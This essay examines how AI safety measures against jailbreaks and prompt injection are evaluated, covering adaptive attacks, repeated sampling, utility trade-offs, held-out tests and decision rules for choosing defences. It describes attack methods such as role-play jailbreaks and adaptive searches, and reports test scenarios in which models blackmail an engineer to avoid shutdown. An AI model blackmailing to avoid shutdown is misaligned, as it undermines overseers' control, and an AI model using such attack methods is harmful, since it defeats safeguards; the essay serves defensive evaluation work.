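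In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI gives no success rate for either model in that passage, but says the evidence came from jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and new rounds of automated attacks.

New attacks are better evidence for comparing two models, because old jailbreaks can favour the newer model. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 200 of 1,000 attacks, independently. If the tester keeps only the 200 attacks that worked on the older model, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on about 40. Old jailbreaks are still useful for checking that a known weakness has not returned.

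Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much a summary can omit. Its summary reports the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but gives no rate. According to a review by Digital Applied (2026), page 95 of the card does give rates for prompt injection in coding tasks. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

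These figures come with the number of attempts and the type of attack, but readers also need to know what the percentages measure. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very robust. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, and every scenario is equally vulnerable, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios.

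Reporting several values of k removes this ambiguity. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists an attack success rate of 0.1% with one attempt and still near zero with 100. The second figure adds information because, if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the success rate would reach about 10% after 100 attempts.

Cards also sometimes report a loss of utility alongside a gain in safety. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that Sonnet 5 is better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, when part of the improvement may come from refusing more often overall.

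A claim can also be precise but narrow. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that the classifier stops the technique in its known form, but not that it would stop 99% of attacks by someone trying to get around it.

### Three views of what a test should measure

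Nasr and colleagues argue that a security claim should be based on tests against the strongest adaptive attacker. As is standard in computer security, they assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence secure if an attack can break it in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors. They consider an evaluation good when the evaluators try hard to break the defence and fail. Even that does not prove that the defence is secure, because a better attacker may succeed.

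This approach does not measure how hard each defence is to break, as Nasr and colleagues state, although a defence that takes a week to break may be more useful to a developer than one that takes a minute. A test that breaks every defence also can't help a developer choose between defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can have value without being fully secure, and they describe detectors as useful but limited because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

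Maple and colleagues want testers to keep reporting the success rate of the best attack configuration, and to add the average across all configurations and the share of requests that at least one configuration can break. A defender who fixes only the weakness that the best configuration exploits may leave others open. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 36 configurations of one attack succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one configuration succeeded on 43%.

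The average can also change which attack looks stronger. Maple and colleagues imagine two attacks whose best results are 80% and 50%. On their measure of sensitivity to settings, the attacks score 0.8 and 0.2, which implies averages of 16% and 40%. The first attack is therefore much weaker in a typical configuration.

But an average depends on which configurations the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, the 36 configurations averaged 15.9%. Six shared one setting and averaged 65.7%, while the other 30 averaged 6%. A tester who tried only those six would have reported an average four times as high, but the same highest result, 81%. Maple and colleagues don't weight configurations by how likely attackers are to use them, so their average doesn't estimate real-world risk. Their method also doesn't adapt attacks to each defence, because it only varies the settings of existing ones.

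The third view is that shared benchmarks, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are preferable. A fixed set of requests with a fixed judge takes few resources to run, and other researchers can repeat the test years later. Maple and colleagues credit HarmBench with making results from different papers easier to compare, but note that it does not settle which attack configuration to use.

Fixed tests also go out of date. Luo and Han tested three old jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The jailbreaks succeeded on 33% to 59% of requests to Llama 3, but on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Plainly worded requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. A benchmark made only of the three jailbreaks would show these two models as almost perfectly safe and miss the failures that need no jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues note that defences with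 near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

It is risky to shortlist defences on a shared benchmark and run the expensive adaptive attacks only on the best few. On Llama 3.3 70B, a shortlist of three based on the static attack would have excluded Model Armor, the second-best defence against the adaptive search. Shared benchmarks are safer for checking whether a new version of a system has become worse.

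### What a fair comparison needs

Safety measures should first be compared at equal utility, because a measure can usually stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. A badly tuned rival can also look worse than it is, as DP-SGD did against other privacy defences until researchers tested it at similar accuracy. The simplest solution is to adjust each measure until all have the same utility and then compare their failure rates.

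Luo and Han considered rejecting any defence that reduced utility by more than 10%. They decided against it because their utility score compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, so a 10% loss has no fixed meaning. Instead, they ranked similar defences by utility and kept the top few. Their results show why utility has to be part of the comparison:

| Input filter | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility |
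|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |

WildGuard stops more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 but reduces utility much more, so neither is clearly better. The combination in the last row beats WildGuard on both scores.

Equal tuning effort matters because trying many settings produces lucky results. Suppose a new measure has 20 equally good settings, and each test has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points better than it is. An older measure tested once, at its default setting, doesn't get this advantage. Testers should try a similar number of settings for each measure, then score the chosen settings on new requests.

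Every defence should also face attacks adapted to it. If researchers adapt attacks only to rival defences, their own defence will look stronger than it is. Luo and Han give every attack the same access and give similar attacks the same number of queries, since real queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may lead to detection. But equal budgets do not guarantee equally good attacks, because a search method that works well against one defence may work poorly against another. A tester can reduce this problem by running several adaptive attacks against each defence and reporting the most successful one.

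Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers also try to break their own defences by hand, since they know the likely weaknesses best. They also recommend giving human attackers full details of the defence and releasing it in a form that others can easily attack.

Results should cover a range of sampling budgets, because one value of k can hide large differences. The table shows how often plainly worded harmful requests succeeded in Luo and Han's tests.

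| Queries per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 16% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 22% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 26% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 27% | 9% |

The order of these models does not change, but the gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 grows from 12 points to 31. A single value of k can also hide the effect of temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 49 decoding settings. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose clearly with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success.

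The curves should include plain repetition as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times without altering it, they succeeded on 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model had reported 88% for its most successful jailbreak and less than 60% for many others, each with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from the number of tries.

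### Why tests must be held out

Developers can improve a test score by training on cases like those in the test, without making the model much safer elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged each version's misbehavior rate over three kinds of scenario.

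| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

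The last two versions are practically tied on this test, but the version trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the two models also differ in other ways.

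Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as their topic. The experiment therefore does not show that advice is always better training data than test-like scenarios. A comparison of two kinds of training data requires equal effort on both, as does a comparison of two defences.

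Kutasov and colleagues still regard direct training as sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak. The safety claim for such training should be equally narrow. A broader claim needs a held-out test that differs in kind from the training data. A random tenth of the training scenarios would not be enough, because a model that had learned to behave well only in scenarios of that type would still pass.

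### Choosing when no measure dominates

A fair comparison may still leave no overall winner. Suppose three measures have these failure rates, all invented:

| Measure | Ordinary use | 100 samples | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| B | 4% | 15% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 35% | 40% |

Each measure is best in one column, so none dominates another. Three common decision rules choose three different measures.

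A weighted average multiplies each failure rate by a weight for that condition's importance, then adds the results. With weights of 0.90 for ordinary use, 0.09 for 100 samples and 0.01 for adaptive attack, A's average is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 90 = 4.5. B's is 5.45 and C's is 21.55, so A has the lowest average failure rate.

One can choose without weighting the conditions by picking the measure whose largest regret is smallest. A measure's regret under one condition is the gap between its failure rate and the lowest rate that any measure achieves there. The lowest rates under the three conditions are 1%, 15% and 40%.

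| Measure | Regret, ordinary use | Regret, 100 samples | Regret, adaptive attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 19 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

B wins because its failure rate is never more than 10 percentage points above that of the best measure. The worst-case rule compares only the measures' highest failure rates, which are 90% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C, so C wins.

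The weighted average is defensible when a developer knows how often each condition occurs and how much harm a failure causes, and sets the weights to reflect both. If one failure under adaptive attack does ten times as much harm as any other, its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.10, and B beats A, 9.95 to 12.6. Even if all failures were equally harmful, moving just over two percentage points of weight from ordinary use to adaptive attack would put B ahead.

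Attackers can also change the weights in the average by attacking more often. A developer might estimate from past records that only 1% of requests come from adaptive attackers, and choose A. But once attackers learn that they can break A 90% of the time, more of them may try. The weighted average therefore suits accidental failures and low-stakes misuse better than determined attacks.

The worst-case rule makes sense when a single success could be catastrophic and a capable attacker is likely to try. But here it favors C over B, which lowers the failure rate under adaptive attack by 10 points and raises it in ordinary use by 16. If the adaptive attacker can do everything the other users can, the adaptive column will always contain the highest rate, so the other two columns never affect the choice. On a weighted average, C would win only if adaptive attack had at least 62% of the weight.

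Minimising the largest regret is reasonable when the developer cannot estimate the weights and wants to avoid a choice that turns out far worse than an available alternative. However, regret depends only on the size of the gap, so a rise from 0% to 10% counts the same as a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first might matter much more to users.

A developer can also set a limit for one condition and choose the measure that does best under another. If no more than 5% of requests may fail in ordinary use, that rules out C, and B is the better of the remaining two under adaptive attack. A limit is often easier to justify than exact weights, but it still needs a reason, because a limit of 3% would leave only A.

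In practice, the choice also depends on factors such as memory use and utility. Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences. In their main tests, the one for security stopped the most attacks and the one for low memory use stopped the fewest. The table shows the trade-offs of each combination, including the average change in utility on three models.

| Priority | Change in utility | Size in billions of parameters | Added delay |
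|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −9.2% | 43.1 | 2.16 s |
| Utility | −7.8% | 35.1 | 0.48 s |
| Low memory use | −9.6% | 7.1 | −0.02 s |

The choice did not carry over completely to newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the security combination raised utility by 1.4%, while the utility combination lowered it by 1.9%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the security combination lowered utility by 0.5% and the utility combination lowered it by 2.5%. The combination that Luo and Han recommend for utility was therefore worse for utility on both models, although the gaps are small and have no published intervals. A developer should repeat the comparison on the model that will use the defence.

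Some researchers avoid weights by averaging each measure's rank over all the tests, but adding a poor measure can then change the order of the others. Suppose someone adds measure D, with failure rates of 2%, 40% and 95%, and then a variant, E, with 3%, 45% and 96%. A is better than both under every condition.

| Measure | Average rank at first | After adding D | After adding D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
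| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| C | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

B starts in first place. Adding D ties it with A, and adding E puts it behind A, even though the failure rates of A and B have not changed. D and E fall between A and B in ordinary use, so B's 3-point deficit there grows from one rank to three. A research group could therefore change the winner of a benchmark just by submitting several versions of a weak method.

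Regret can have the same problem. Suppose a new measure F, with failure rates of 18%, 19% and 20%, is added to the original three. The lowest rate under adaptive attack falls from 40% to 20%. B's largest regret rises to 30 while C's stays at 20, so C now ranks ahead of B. C stays ahead even if the developer later rejects F because it ruins utility. Weighted averages and worst-case scores avoid this, because each measure's score depends only on its own failure rates. A developer who uses ranks or regret should first remove any measure that another one dominates or that fails the utility requirement.
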